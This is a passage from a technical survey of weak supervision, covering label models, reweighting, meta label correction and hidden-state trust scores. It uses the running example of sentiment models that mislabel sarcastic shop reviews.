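| Average | 67.8 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

*Accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 score for the others, in percent.*

According to the paper's table, partitioning alone added 3.8 points on average and copying votes alone added 13.1. The paper's text swaps the two figures. Once LIGER had copied the votes, partitioning added only 1.1 points. On the weather tweets it added 2 points, which is one tweet in a test set of 50.

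The basketball task accounts for much of the difference between the two components. Without it, copying votes alone added 7.3 points on average and partitioning alone added 5.8. Most of these functions were also narrow rules that abstained often, so copying had many gaps to fill. The shop's sentiment models vote on every review, so they would gain nothing from copying. The column for parts alone is therefore more relevant to the shop, and its effects ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16.

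Chen and colleagues tried up to ten parts, and the best number in the table was between one and seven. With so few parts, one part could easily contain both a small error slice and many ordinary examples. These results are from 2022 and depend on the embeddings available then.

### Functions that are worse than chance

LIGER assumes that every function does better than chance in every part. Without partitioning, the triplet method requires this only on average over the pool, and the shop's models meet that requirement with an accuracy of 82%. The stricter assumption fails if any part consists mostly of sarcastic reviews.

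If k-means separated the sarcastic reviews perfectly, LIGER would estimate that each model is right on 70% of them, when the true figure is 30%. When all three models agreed on a sarcastic review, LIGER would give their answer a 93% chance of being right, when the true chance is 7%. Majority voting also lowers accuracy on sarcastic reviews, from 30% for each model alone to 22%. But the majority is right on 99% of ordinary reviews, so accuracy over the whole pool rises from 82% to 84%, and a team that checked only the overall figure would conclude that the extra models had helped.

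Gold labels can reveal the problem. The triplet formula already gives the size of the accuracies, so the gold labels only have to show whether the votes in a slice are mostly right or mostly wrong. With 10 gold labels from the sarcastic slice, there is about a 4% chance that at least half of the combined labels on those 10 examples will be correct, compared with 15% for a single model's labels. Reversing the combined labels in that slice would make 78% of them right and bring accuracy over the whole pool to 95%.

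If two models err independently and agree on fewer than half of the examples, one of them must be worse than chance. Suppose the third model was right on 80% of the sarcastic reviews. It would agree with each of the other two only 38% of the time. The triplet formula discards this evidence because it uses absolute values. LIGER would treat all three models as better than chance, and its labels for the slice would be 43% correct, compared with 83% if it used the right signs. The shop would still need gold labels to find out which signs are right.

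*VoirDire* (2026), a method for panels of language-model judges, proves a related limit, which is that the judges' outputs alone cannot show which of their shared tendencies reflects the quality they are supposed to measure. It therefore makes controlled changes to superficial features of the text, such as its formatting, and gives less weight to tendencies that respond to them. This raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points over existing ways of combining judges. The shop could try something similar by rewriting some sarcastic reviews in plain language without changing the opinion. If the models' votes changed, the models would be reacting to the tone. But the person rewriting the reviews would have to understand the sarcasm, and could just as well provide gold labels.

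### FABLE

A label model can also let accuracy vary with the input without dividing the pool into separate parts. Zhang, Song and Ratner (2022), in *Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision*, introduced FABLE, which assumes that each class has three hidden subtypes and that every labeling function has its own error rates for each subtype. For an input $x$ of true class $k$, the probability of a set of votes is

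$$P(\text{votes}\mid y=k,\,x)=\sum_{m=1}^{3}\pi_{km}(x)\prod_j P(\text{vote}_j\mid y=k,\ \text{subtype } m).$$

The weights $\pi_{km}(x)$ come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes similar predictions for similar inputs. In the shop's pool, sarcastic praise could form one subtype of the positive class and sincere praise another. A review could belong partly to both, whereas LIGER assigns each review to one part. The subtypes also allow for shared errors, since several functions can have high error rates on the same subtype.

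Zhang and colleagues tested FABLE on eleven datasets without using any gold labels. Its average score, which combines accuracy and F1, was 68.6, compared with 66.6 for a simple majority vote, 61.5 for the same kind of mixture without input features, and 59.4 for the triplet method. FABLE had the best score on only one dataset. It beat majority vote on six, and almost three quarters of its total advantage over majority vote came from one collection of text messages. About half of its advantage over the mixture without features came from a single dataset, on chemicals and diseases, where the simpler model had relied too heavily on one subtype.

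The results were clearer on 50 artificial datasets in which Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly the functions' correctness depended on the input. FABLE's advantage over the mixture without features tended to be larger when that dependence was stronger, with a correlation of just under 0.5. This suggests that input features help when errors are concentrated in particular regions, although the average gain on the benchmark datasets was only modest.

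Neural networks can also use input features, but their results varied much more. One such method, Denoise, scored 87.4 to FABLE's 48.8 on the text messages, but 19.7 to FABLE's 83.6 on the tennis data. Zhang and colleagues think the neural methods performed worse because there were no gold examples for tuning them. A team with a gold set could at least check whether Denoise had failed on the team's task.

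FABLE would probably make the same mistake as LIGER on sarcastic reviews, because it starts from the majority vote and uses a prior that assumes the functions do better than random guessing. With the published settings and the shop's 10,000 reviews, this prior is equivalent to having already seen each function cast 30 million correct votes and one wrong vote for each subtype, so a few thousand sarcastic reviews could hardly outweigh it.

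More recent methods for language-model judges let reliability vary in other ways. *AGORA* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is on each dimension of quality and shares evidence between the dimensions. On 100 random panels, its scores correlated more closely with human ratings than those of standard methods. But it learns only from the judges, so it inherits any bias they all share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also works without true labels. It estimates the reliability of each panel decision from how judgments vary between judges and under small changes to the input.

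### Label models that use gold labels

A team with gold labels can fit the label model to them directly. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) uses the functions' votes as the inputs to a small supervised model and assumes that the functions are independent, which keeps the number of parameters low. The result is a weighted vote in which a function that is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so its votes count as evidence for the opposite class. The shop would have to fit the weights separately for sarcastic reviews, though, because each of its models is right 82% of the time over the whole gold set and would get a positive weight.

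A team could also repair the functions. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) treats each function as a conditional rule and changes its output for some inputs. The method searches for the smallest changes that make each function accurate enough and give enough support to the correct label of every gold example. A rule that outputs "positive" for the word "great" might then output "negative" for "oh great". Discarding weak functions is simpler but may waste information. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of labels, calibrating every language-model judge on a panel usually works better than keeping only the most accurate ones.

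Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, use gold labels to work out how far the combined labels can be trusted in any group of examples. They first measure averages over the pool, such as how often a function disagrees with the majority, which needs no labels, and how often it is wrong, which they estimate from 100 gold labels. They then consider every way of assigning label probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ to the $n$ examples that matches these averages within a margin of error. Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of all such assignments. For a group $I$ and a label $y$, the confidence interval runs from the lowest to the highest average probability in $\mathcal U$:

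$$\left[\ \min_{\mathcal U}\ \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}p_i(y),\quad \max_{\mathcal U}\ \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}p_i(y)\ \right].$$

For example, a team might take all the examples that its label model gives at least a 90% probability of being positive. If the interval for the share that are actually positive runs from 50% to 70%, the label model is overconfident and the team should not accept those labels.

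The method doesn't assume that the functions are independent or better than chance. If the margins of error cover all the true averages with 95% probability, then there is at least a 95% probability that the intervals for all groups are correct at once. A team can therefore look at the results, choose a suspicious group and examine smaller groups inside it without invalidating the intervals. Álvarez and colleagues mostly used narrower margins of one standard error in their experiments, and the intervals still contained the true proportions every time.

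They also derived a way of combining votes that minimizes the worst-case loss over $\mathcal U$. Across eight datasets, its labels were wrong 18% of the time on average. An earlier worst-case method with the same 100 gold labels had an average error rate of about 25%, and the five methods without gold labels, including majority vote, Snorkel and the triplet method, had rates between 28% and 33%. Part of the gap may arise because some of the older methods could not handle abstentions or probabilistic votes, so Álvarez and colleagues had to convert these into ordinary labels.

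Because the method assumes so little, its intervals can be wide, especially for small groups or with few functions. Suppose the shop has only its original sentiment model and knows that the model's overall error rate is 18%. All 1,800 errors could be among the 2,000 sarcastic reviews, or none could, so the error rate in that slice could be anything from 0% to 90%. To narrow the interval, the shop has to measure the error rate on sarcastic reviews as well. With 40 gold labels from the slice and a margin of one standard error, the interval would run from about 63% to 77%.

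## The case for weighting or trusting each example separately

Using a separate noise matrix for each cluster assumes that every review in the cluster is equally likely to have a wrong label, and that the error rate jumps at the cluster's edge. The actual error rate probably changes more gradually. A review can be faintly ironic, or sincere for five sentences and sarcastic in the sixth. The chance that the shop's sentiment model mislabels such a review may be anywhere between the 5% for ordinary reviews and the 70% for sarcastic ones, but clustering puts it in one group or the other.

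Scoring each weak label separately avoids the need to pick a number of clusters or write a membership rule. The score can also separate right labels from wrong ones inside a slice. For example, if a laughing emoji marks the sarcastic reviews that the supervisor gets right, scoring can avoid downweighting those labels. But the gold labels then have to determine a whole function of the input instead of a few error rates.

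### Weights from the gold set's gradient

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, derive such weights while the student trains. Their principle is that a weakly labeled example deserves weight if training on it lowers the student's loss on the gold set. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of pool examples, give example $i$ a provisional weight $\epsilon_i$, and take a trial step from the student's current parameters $\theta$:

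$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\theta-\alpha\sum_i\epsilon_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

2. Measure the average loss on the gold examples, $L_{\text{gold}}$, at the trial parameters.
3. Work out how fast that loss falls as $\epsilon_i$ rises from zero. By the chain rule, the answer is

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{gold}}(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial\epsilon_i}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{gold}}(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta).$$

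4. Set negative values to zero, rescale the rest to add up to one, return to $\theta$ and take the real step with these weights.

An example gets a large weight when its gradient points in the same direction as the gold gradient. Within one layer, the dot product of a pool example's gradient and a gold example's gradient is the similarity of their inputs times the similarity of their error signals, as in InfEmbed. A pool review therefore gets weight if it resembles gold reviews and its label moves the student in the same direction as theirs.

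A negative product suggests that the label is wrong and, when there are only two classes, that the opposite label is right. The method doesn't use the opposite label, because training a model to increase its loss on an example tends to be unstable. The extra computation makes training take about three times as long.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs after changing 40% of the labels to a single class. With ten gold images per class, the student reached 86.7% accuracy, compared with 59.5% without any correction. A much simpler procedure, stopping ordinary training early and then finetuning the student on the same gold images, reached 85.2%. When the researchers instead flipped 40% of the labels uniformly at random, random weights did almost as well as learned ones, at 86.1% against 86.9%. Uniform noise is therefore a poor test of whether a method makes good use of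 its gold labels.

In the test with one target class, using just 15 gold images in total lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further improvement. A team with 200 gold labels may not do as well, because the errors in that test followed a single pattern across the whole dataset, so any gold image could help to reveal it. In the shop's data, only about 40 of the gold reviews provide any evidence about sarcasm.

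### Noisy weights in a slice with few gold examples

Consider a review of sarcastic praise that the supervisor has wrongly marked negative. Let $k_s$ be its similarity to a gold review of sarcastic praise and $k_o$ its similarity to a sincere complaint, which may use much the same words. For simplicity, suppose that gold reviews of the opposite opinion have the same similarities with a minus sign. If the student is currently wrong by $r_s$ on sarcastic gold reviews and by $r_o$ on ordinary ones (the probability it gives to the wrong class), the weight of the bad label is proportional to

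$$160\,r_o k_o-40\,r_s k_s.$$

At the start of training, the student gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so $r_s=r_o$. The bad label then gets a weight of zero only if $k_s$ is at least four times $k_o$, because ordinary reviews outnumber sarcastic ones in the gold set by four to one. Once the student has learned from the weak labels, it is wrong by about 0.05 on ordinary reviews and 0.70 on sarcastic ones, and the expression becomes $8k_o-28k_s$. The method then gives the bad label a weight of zero unless $k_o$ is more than 3.5 times $k_s$. This is attractive because the gold gradient concentrates on whatever the student gets wrong, without anyone having to name the slice.

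*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) proves when this kind of weighting works for very wide networks. Early in training, the weights of correct labels rise to one and those of wrong labels fall to zero. They stay there until the student fits the gold set. After that, the gold gradient is close to zero and smaller than the approximation errors, so wrong labels can regain weight. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the weights of wrong labels drifted slightly upward late in training. A student could fit 40 sarcastic gold reviews quickly, especially if its training data also includes them, as Ren and colleagues assume.

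The proof also requires inputs of the same class to be similar and inputs of different classes to be dissimilar, at least after subtracting a constant. Sarcastic praise that reads like a sincere complaint breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the slice where the shop most needs it.

Even if the similarities have the right sign on average, a sum over a few gold examples is noisy. Suppose we ignore the ordinary reviews, and the similarities within the slice have a standard deviation five times their mean. A sum over 40 gold reviews then has the wrong sign about 10% of the time, and a sum over 10 about 26% of the time. Counting wrong labels across the whole slice would mislead the shop less often, below 1% of the time with 40 gold reviews and about 15% with 10. The weights of similar pool reviews also depend on the same few gold reviews, so they tend to be wrong together, and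 a student can learn an error that follows a pattern.

### Meta-Weight-Net and meta label correction

*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) replaces the separate weights with one function, a small network that takes an example's current training loss and outputs a weight for that example. The network is trained to reduce the gold loss. *CMW-Net* (2022), a later version that also takes account of classes, points out that many hand-designed weighting rules are special cases of such a function. Some of these rules favor examples with low loss, which are more likely to have correct labels, and others favor examples with high loss, which are more likely to be rare.

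Neither rule works for the shop. After ordinary training, the student's loss is about 0.05 on a correctly labeled ordinary review, 0.36 on a wrongly labeled sarcastic one, 1.2 on a correctly labeled sarcastic one and 3.0 on a wrongly labeled ordinary one. The right weights would alternate between high and low as the loss increases. A flexible network could learn that pattern if the four losses stayed distinct, but in practice they would spread out and overlap, and two examples with the same loss always get the same weight.

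*Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) trains the weighting network without gold labels. It replaces the gold loss with a noise-tolerant loss on the weak labels, such as mean absolute error, and reports results on par with methods that use gold examples. With two classes, however, mean absolute error is lowest when the student gives the majority label with full confidence. The majority label is wrong among sarcastic reviews, so the shop would still need its gold set.

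Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, use the second network to change labels instead of weighting them. It takes the student's internal features for an input, together with the weak label, and outputs a probability for every class. The student trains on these probabilities. After one or more steps, the method adjusts the correcting network to reduce the student's loss on the gold set, and the two networks continue training together. Because the corrections depend on the input, the network could learn to reverse labels on sarcastic reviews and leave the others alone. It is in effect a noise matrix that varies smoothly with the input, though the gold set has to be large enough to fit far more parameters than a few error rates.

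### Reweighting compared with a noise matrix

Hendrycks and colleagues compared gold loss correction, their single-matrix method, with the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues. They reported the area under the error curve, averaged over several gold-set sizes. This area is roughly the student's mean error across noise strengths from 0% to 100%.

| Dataset | No correction | Reweighting | Gold loss correction |
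|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 30.6 | 15.4 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.6 | 27.3 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.4 | 70.0 | 30.2 |

*Mean area under the error curve, in percent.*

These gaps overstate the general advantage of a matrix. All the noise was class-dependent, the kind a single matrix describes. The average also includes noise strengths at which most labels are wrong. A matrix can still extract information from those labels, but reweighting depends on finding the few correct ones. Reweighting also did worse on both CIFAR datasets as the gold set grew. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, its error rose from 30.5% to 33.3% as the gold share went from 5% to 25%. More correct labels should not hurt, so the implementation or its settings may have been poorly suited to these tests.

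The experiment on labels from a weak classifier, where the errors did depend on the input, did not include reweighting. Zheng and colleagues come closer to the missing comparison by testing Meta-Weight-Net, gold loss correction and their own method with the same student networks, on both artificial class-dependent noise and the natural errors in Clothing1M.

| Dataset | Gold labels | Meta-Weight-Net | Gold loss correction | Meta label correction |
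|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG news | 400 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 500 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 500 | 49.5 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| Yahoo answers | 1,000 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Clothing1M | 50,000 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

*Student's accuracy, in percent. All rows except Clothing1M are averages over two kinds of artificial noise at ten strengths.*

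The matrix beat Meta-Weight-Net by 8 to 21 points on artificial noise but had no lead on Clothing1M, probably in part because the errors there are natural. Clothing1M also has far more gold labels and only one level of noise, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of errors that depend on the input. Meta label correction was best in every row, including the four text datasets with gold sets not much larger than the shop's. On text, a few hundred gold labels were enough to train a correcting network, at least when the errors followed a simple pattern.

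A second, looser comparison uses human labels. On the hardest of Wei and colleagues' human labels for CIFAR-10, forward correction reached 79.8% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues reached 85.6% on the same labels with a form of reweighting that takes little compute and checks each label against the gold examples with the most similar embeddings. However, they had 2,000 gold images, and the two results come from separate experiments, so the 6-point gap is only suggestive.

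### Trust functions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues estimate a trust score for every weak label before training the student. They run the supervisor on questions with known answers and record its hidden state, the vector of internal activations, at the last token of each answer. They train a small network to predict from this vector whether the answer is right. They then use the network to score the supervisor's answers to new questions and train the student on the highest-scoring ones as if they were correct.

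In their main experiment, the supervisor was OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and the largest student was OLMo2-13B. They trained the scoring network on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and used it to filter answers to five other sets of questions. The supervisor's accuracy on those five sets was 43.1%.

| Labels used to train OLMo2-13B | Accuracy |
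|---|---|
| None | 73.8 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7 |
| Weak labels with the highest supervisor confidence | 75.1 |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7 |
| Weak labels ranked highest by a separate reward model | 78.4 |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9 |
| True labels | 81.2 |

*Average accuracy on five question sets, in percent. Each trained student used the same number of examples.*

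Filtering by trust recovered 96% of the improvement that true labels gave, while unfiltered weak labels recovered 12%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared filtering with true labels across eight pairs of supervisor and student. They found no significant difference in five pairs, a significant advantage for filtering in one, and a significant disadvantage in two, including one with the OLMo2-13B student (p = 0.026). The tests were one-sided, in whichever direction the results pointed. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and none of the three differences would then be significant at the 5% level.

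The scoring network, however, learned from about 100,000 gold-labeled questions, 500 times as many as the shop's gold reviews. MMLU's training split also includes questions from other collections, including ARC and OpenBookQA, which supplied three of the five question sets. The network had therefore probably been trained on many of the questions in those three sets. Its AUC there (the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one) was between 0.996 and 1.000 for the OLMo2 supervisor. On the other two sets, SciQ and SocialIQA, the AUC was 0.78 and 0.69, which is probably a better guide to how the method would do on new material.

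In a test on chess puzzles, the AUC rose with the size of the gold set, from 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Even 100 labels produce a useful score, but it is far less precise than the scores behind the main results. A team also can't reuse a scoring network from a different kind of task. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than chance. Transfer works between tasks with the same format, so the shop would do best to take a large labeled set of reviews from elsewhere and run its own supervisor on them.

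A high AUC also doesn't prove that a score does more than find slices. A score that only detected sarcasm, without separating the sarcastic reviews with wrong labels from those with correct ones, would have an AUC of 0.85 on the shop's pool. That is higher than the 0.76 from 100 chess labels.

The team also has to decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000, and they needed the true labels to count them. They also propose a rule that requires only a labeled sample from the new task. If $n$ labels in the sample score above a threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

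$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The team keeps the lowest threshold at which this bound meets its target. In chess, with 3,000 labeled puzzles, a target of 10% errors and $\delta$ = 0.1, the rule kept 16% of the pool and met the target. However, the bound is strictly valid only for one threshold chosen in advance, and after a correction for trying 3,000 thresholds, none qualified. For the same target, even an uncorrected bound would require the shop to have 116 gold reviews above the threshold, all with correct weak labels. The shop could not reuse the reviews that had trained the scoring network.

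### Selecting labels by agreement

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) selects labels without training a scoring network. Its student learns to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. To produce the weak labels, a language model judges each step under three different prompts, and three models try to complete the reasoning from that step and check whether they reach the known final answer. A majority vote decides the label.

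The method then checks whether the supervisors agree on each step and whether they tend to agree on its 20 nearest neighbors in an embedding space. About 62% of labels passed both checks. A student trained only on these had an F1 of about 64% when picking the best of eight answers on a type of cell it had not seen in training, almost the same as a student trained on every label. Adding labels on which the supervisors disagreed, but whose neighbors passed the check, improved the result, although training on those labels alone worked poorly. Chan and colleagues also selected 100,000 chains of reasoning, balanced across the four combinations of passing and failing the two checks. A student trained on these scored about 64.5%, compared with 64.0% for one trained on all 351,000 chains, so the reduction in labels is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

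Filtering by agreement alone would be risky for the shop. With the three independent sentiment models from the earlier example, a filter for unanimous labels would keep 86% of ordinary reviews and 37% of sarcastic ones, but 93% of the sarcastic labels it kept would be wrong. The neighborhood check can help if sarcastic reviews lie close together, because they would show low agreement as a group and the filter would drop most of them, including the unanimous ones. If all three models mislabeled the same sarcastic reviews, however, the wrong labels would pass both checks.

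### Filtering a slice and correcting it

The choice between scores and slices also affects which examples the student can learn from. With a perfect trust score, the shop would keep 8,200 labels, all correct, including 600 on sarcastic reviews. That would be better than reversing the whole slice, which leaves 1,000 wrong labels. But computing a perfect score would require distinguishing sarcastic praise from sarcastic complaints, which is the task the supervisor fails at. A score that only detects sarcasm would rank all 2,000 sarcastic reviews last, and a strict filter would then remove them. That would leave the student with no examples of sarcasm, whereas reversing their labels would give it 2,000, with 70% labeled correctly.

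Filters remove difficult material in practice. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that the trust filter for their smallest supervisor selected 239 of the 335 easiest problems but only 14 of the 890 hardest. The students still improved on other competition problems nearly as much as students trained with correct answers, so they could apply what they had learned from easier problems to harder ones. This may work for mathematics because hard problems follow the same rules as easy ones. It may not work for sarcasm, because a student that learns to take ordinary reviews literally will get sarcastic ones wrong.

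With two classes, a team can also use well-calibrated trust scores to correct labels, by reversing any label whose score is below 50%. With ten classes, a low score shows that the label is probably wrong but not which of the other nine is right. To find the right label, the team needs a noise matrix for the slice or a correcting network like that of Zheng and colleagues.

Scoring examples individually helps only if something in the input, or in the supervisor's hidden state, predicts which labels inside the slice are wrong. The shop could look for such a predictor among its 40 sarcastic gold reviews, 28 with wrong weak labels and 12 with right ones. With so few reviews, a useless score would have an expected AUC of 0.5 and a standard error of about 0.10. An AUC of 0.7 would therefore be only two standard errors better than chance, even on reviews held out of the scorer's training.

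## Which model's embeddings reveal the supervisor's errors

Clustering, local noise matrices and many trust scores all use an embedding of each input, and a team has to choose which model produces it. The supervisor's own hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its answer. The student is usually the larger model, so its embeddings may separate inputs that the supervisor confuses. An independent general-purpose model, such as CLIP for photographs or a text-embedding model for reviews, has the advantage of not being trained on the supervisor's data or the weak labels.

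The main risk is choosing a model that doesn't represent the property behind the errors. For example, if the shop's sentiment model responds only to the word "great", it gives the same vector to "Great battery, it lasts a whole week" and "Great battery, it lasts a whole hour", and no clustering method can separate them. In the extreme case, the vectors reflect only the label the model is about to give, so the 5,000 reviews with positive weak labels all look alike. Of these labels, 900 are wrong (700 on sarcastic reviews and 200 on others). Any cluster of these reviews will therefore have an error rate of about 18%, apart from chance variation, and more gold labels would only make the estimate of that rate more precise.

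More often, the vectors differ slightly. Suppose an embedding has 128 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and reviews with wrong weak labels are shifted by 2 along one of them. The average squared distance between two reviews is 256 if both labels are right or both are wrong, and 260 otherwise, so clustering would barely detect the difference. Yet a classifier that used only that dimension would have an AUC of 0.92. A simple classifier based on the difference between the two groups' averages would reach about 0.84 if trained on the shop's gold set of 36 wrong and 164 right weak labels. A probe, meaning a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, can therefore find errors that clustering misses.

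### Smooth labels and smooth errors

An embedding is smooth for the true label if nearby inputs usually have the same true label. Slice discovery needs a different property, which is that nearby inputs have a similar chance of receiving a wrong weak label. Three idealized embeddings of the shop's reviews show how far the two can diverge:

| What the embedding captures | Neighbors with the same true label | Error rate in each region | Error rate in each region, positive weak labels only |
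|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's opinion | 100% | 18% everywhere | 0% or 100% |
| Sarcasm | 50% | 5% or 70% | 5% or 70% |
| The weak label | 70% | 18% everywhere | 18% everywhere |

Of the three embeddings, the sarcasm embedding is the least smooth for the true label, but it is the only one where clustering reveals the error slice. The opinion embedding becomes useful once the shop looks at positive and negative weak labels separately. Among reviews with a positive weak label, that label is wrong exactly when the customer is unhappy, so an embedding that is smooth for the true label is also smooth for the error. With an embedding this good, the shop would hardly need the supervisor, since a few gold labels would be enough to classify every review.

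Chen and colleagues distinguish the two properties in the theory behind their label model, LIGER, but in their experiments they measured the smoothness of the true label by counting how often nearby examples had different labels. They set the term for changes in a labeling function's accuracy to zero because each of their functions votes for only one class. This is reasonable for a rule that only votes "spam", because its vote is wrong exactly when the comment is not spam. The shop's model votes both ways, so the shop would have to measure the smoothness of the errors directly or check each weak label separately.

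### The supervisor's own hidden states

A model can give a wrong answer while its hidden states contain the right one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can recover both the model's answer and the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and that comparing the two helps detect mistakes. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where a model had chosen the wrong candidate from about 50. A linear probe on the final layer still identified the correct one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

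Hidden states can also predict an error before the model answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations recorded just after models with 7 to 70 billion parameters had read a trivia question. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right, including on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence.

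A team still has to choose which hidden state to use. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared several when they built their trust scores. Their supervisor had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They trained each scoring network on 50,000 chess puzzles and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Hidden state | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last token of the answer, layer 1 | 0.765 |
| Last token of the answer, layer 13 | 0.928 |
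| Last token of the answer, layer 28 | 0.956 |
| Last token of the question, layer 28 | 0.744 |
| Average over all tokens of the answer, layer 28 | 0.770 |

Choosing the wrong token hurt the results about as much as choosing the wrong layer. Averaging over tokens, a common way to turn a text into one vector, lost most of the signal. The state at the end of the answer probably works best because it reflects both the puzzle and the supervisor's move, and whether a label is wrong depends on both. A classifier like the shop's may produce its label without writing any text. If it is built on a language model, the shop could append the label to the review, run the model again and take the state at the last token.

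In another test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues compressed the 1,024-dimensional hidden states with principal component analysis. The AUC was 0.87 with 16 dimensions, 0.93 with 256 and 0.91 without compression. This is encouraging for a team with few gold labels, because the compression needs no labels and leaves the probe fewer weights to learn. However, they trained the probe on 50,000 gold labels, and compression can discard a faint signal.

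None of these results show that the supervisor's states contain more information about its errors than another model's would. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether one model would answer correctly. The probes used that model's own states, the states of another of the three, or vectors from an embedding model. On mathematics problems, outside models predicted errors as well as the model's own states did. On factual questions, the model's own states had only a small advantage over the embedding model, and for two of the three models, another language model's states worked equally well.

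The models may have performed similarly because they tended to get the same questions wrong. They were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but still none on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which Ashuach and colleagues take as a sign that it comes from the model retrieving facts from memory.

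This comparison puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. A probe trained on a second model's states partly learns to recognize questions that the second model can answer, and on the selected questions, the first model fails whenever the second succeeds. Some of the 5% could therefore come from how the questions were selected. But the outside probes had the same disadvantage in mathematics and did no worse there, so the selection probably doesn't explain all of the advantage on factual questions.

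*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when models predicted behavior instead of correctness. Two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, learned from the same data to predict their own behavior and each other's. Each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. For the shop, the supervisor's states would be most useful if the supervisor detects sarcasm internally but doesn't use this information when choosing a label, and they can't help if it never detects sarcasm.

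Another objection to using the audited model's own vectors is that a model that fits its training data perfectly may have memorized the rare cases, as Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) point out in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. In a set of celebrity photographs where most of the older people were men, a classifier could memorize the few older women it was trained on and give them vectors unlike those of older women it had never seen. The new faces would then not form a consistent group. Jain and colleagues found that their method worked less well with such vectors, and they used CLIP instead.

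### The student's embeddings

A large pretrained student may represent sarcasm even though the supervisor doesn't. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyzes how this difference affects the errors the student learns, for models that fit a linear function to fixed embeddings with squared loss. An embedding's principal part consists of the directions that a sample captures reliably, and only what a model learns through these directions affects its predictions on new data.

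Let $y$ be the vector of true labels for the $n$ pool examples. The matrices $P_w$ and $P_s$ keep the part of any set of labels that the supervisor and the student, respectively, can express through their principal directions. Up to a small error, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those it would make after training on correct labels is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big\lVert P_s\,(I-P_w)\,y\big\rVert^2.$$

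The term $(I-P_w)y$ is the part of the truth that the supervisor cannot represent, which is the source of its errors. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps only the errors that the student can represent, and the student copies these.

Xue and colleagues give an example in which the supervisor's main feature mixes the true label with independent noise, with the label contributing 60% of the variance. The supervisor's squared error is 0.40, of which 0.24 comes from the noise and 0.16 from predictions that are too close to zero. The student's main feature is the true label itself, so the student cannot express the noise in a way that carries over to new data. Its error is only 0.16, even though it fits the weak labels almost perfectly in training. By the same formula, the student's error would be the full 0.40 if its principal features also included the noise, so a richer embedding can make a student reproduce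 more of its supervisor's errors.

The formula also gives a reason to search the student's embeddings. With enough gold labels, a linear probe on the student's principal features could predict part of the supervisor's errors, in both size and direction, and that part would be the same $P_s(I-P_w)y$. The student doesn't learn any error that this probe can't predict. In the shop's case, a student that represents both the customer's real opinion and the literal wording would copy the errors on sarcastic reviews, but its embeddings could also be used to find those errors. The argument is exact only for linear models on fixed embeddings. Finetuning on the weak labels changes the embeddings and could pull together the reviews that the shop wants to separate, so extracting the embeddings before finetuning is safer.

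Ashuach and colleagues offer some indirect support for using a larger model. When they added a 32-billion-parameter model, its richer representations strengthened the outside probes, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

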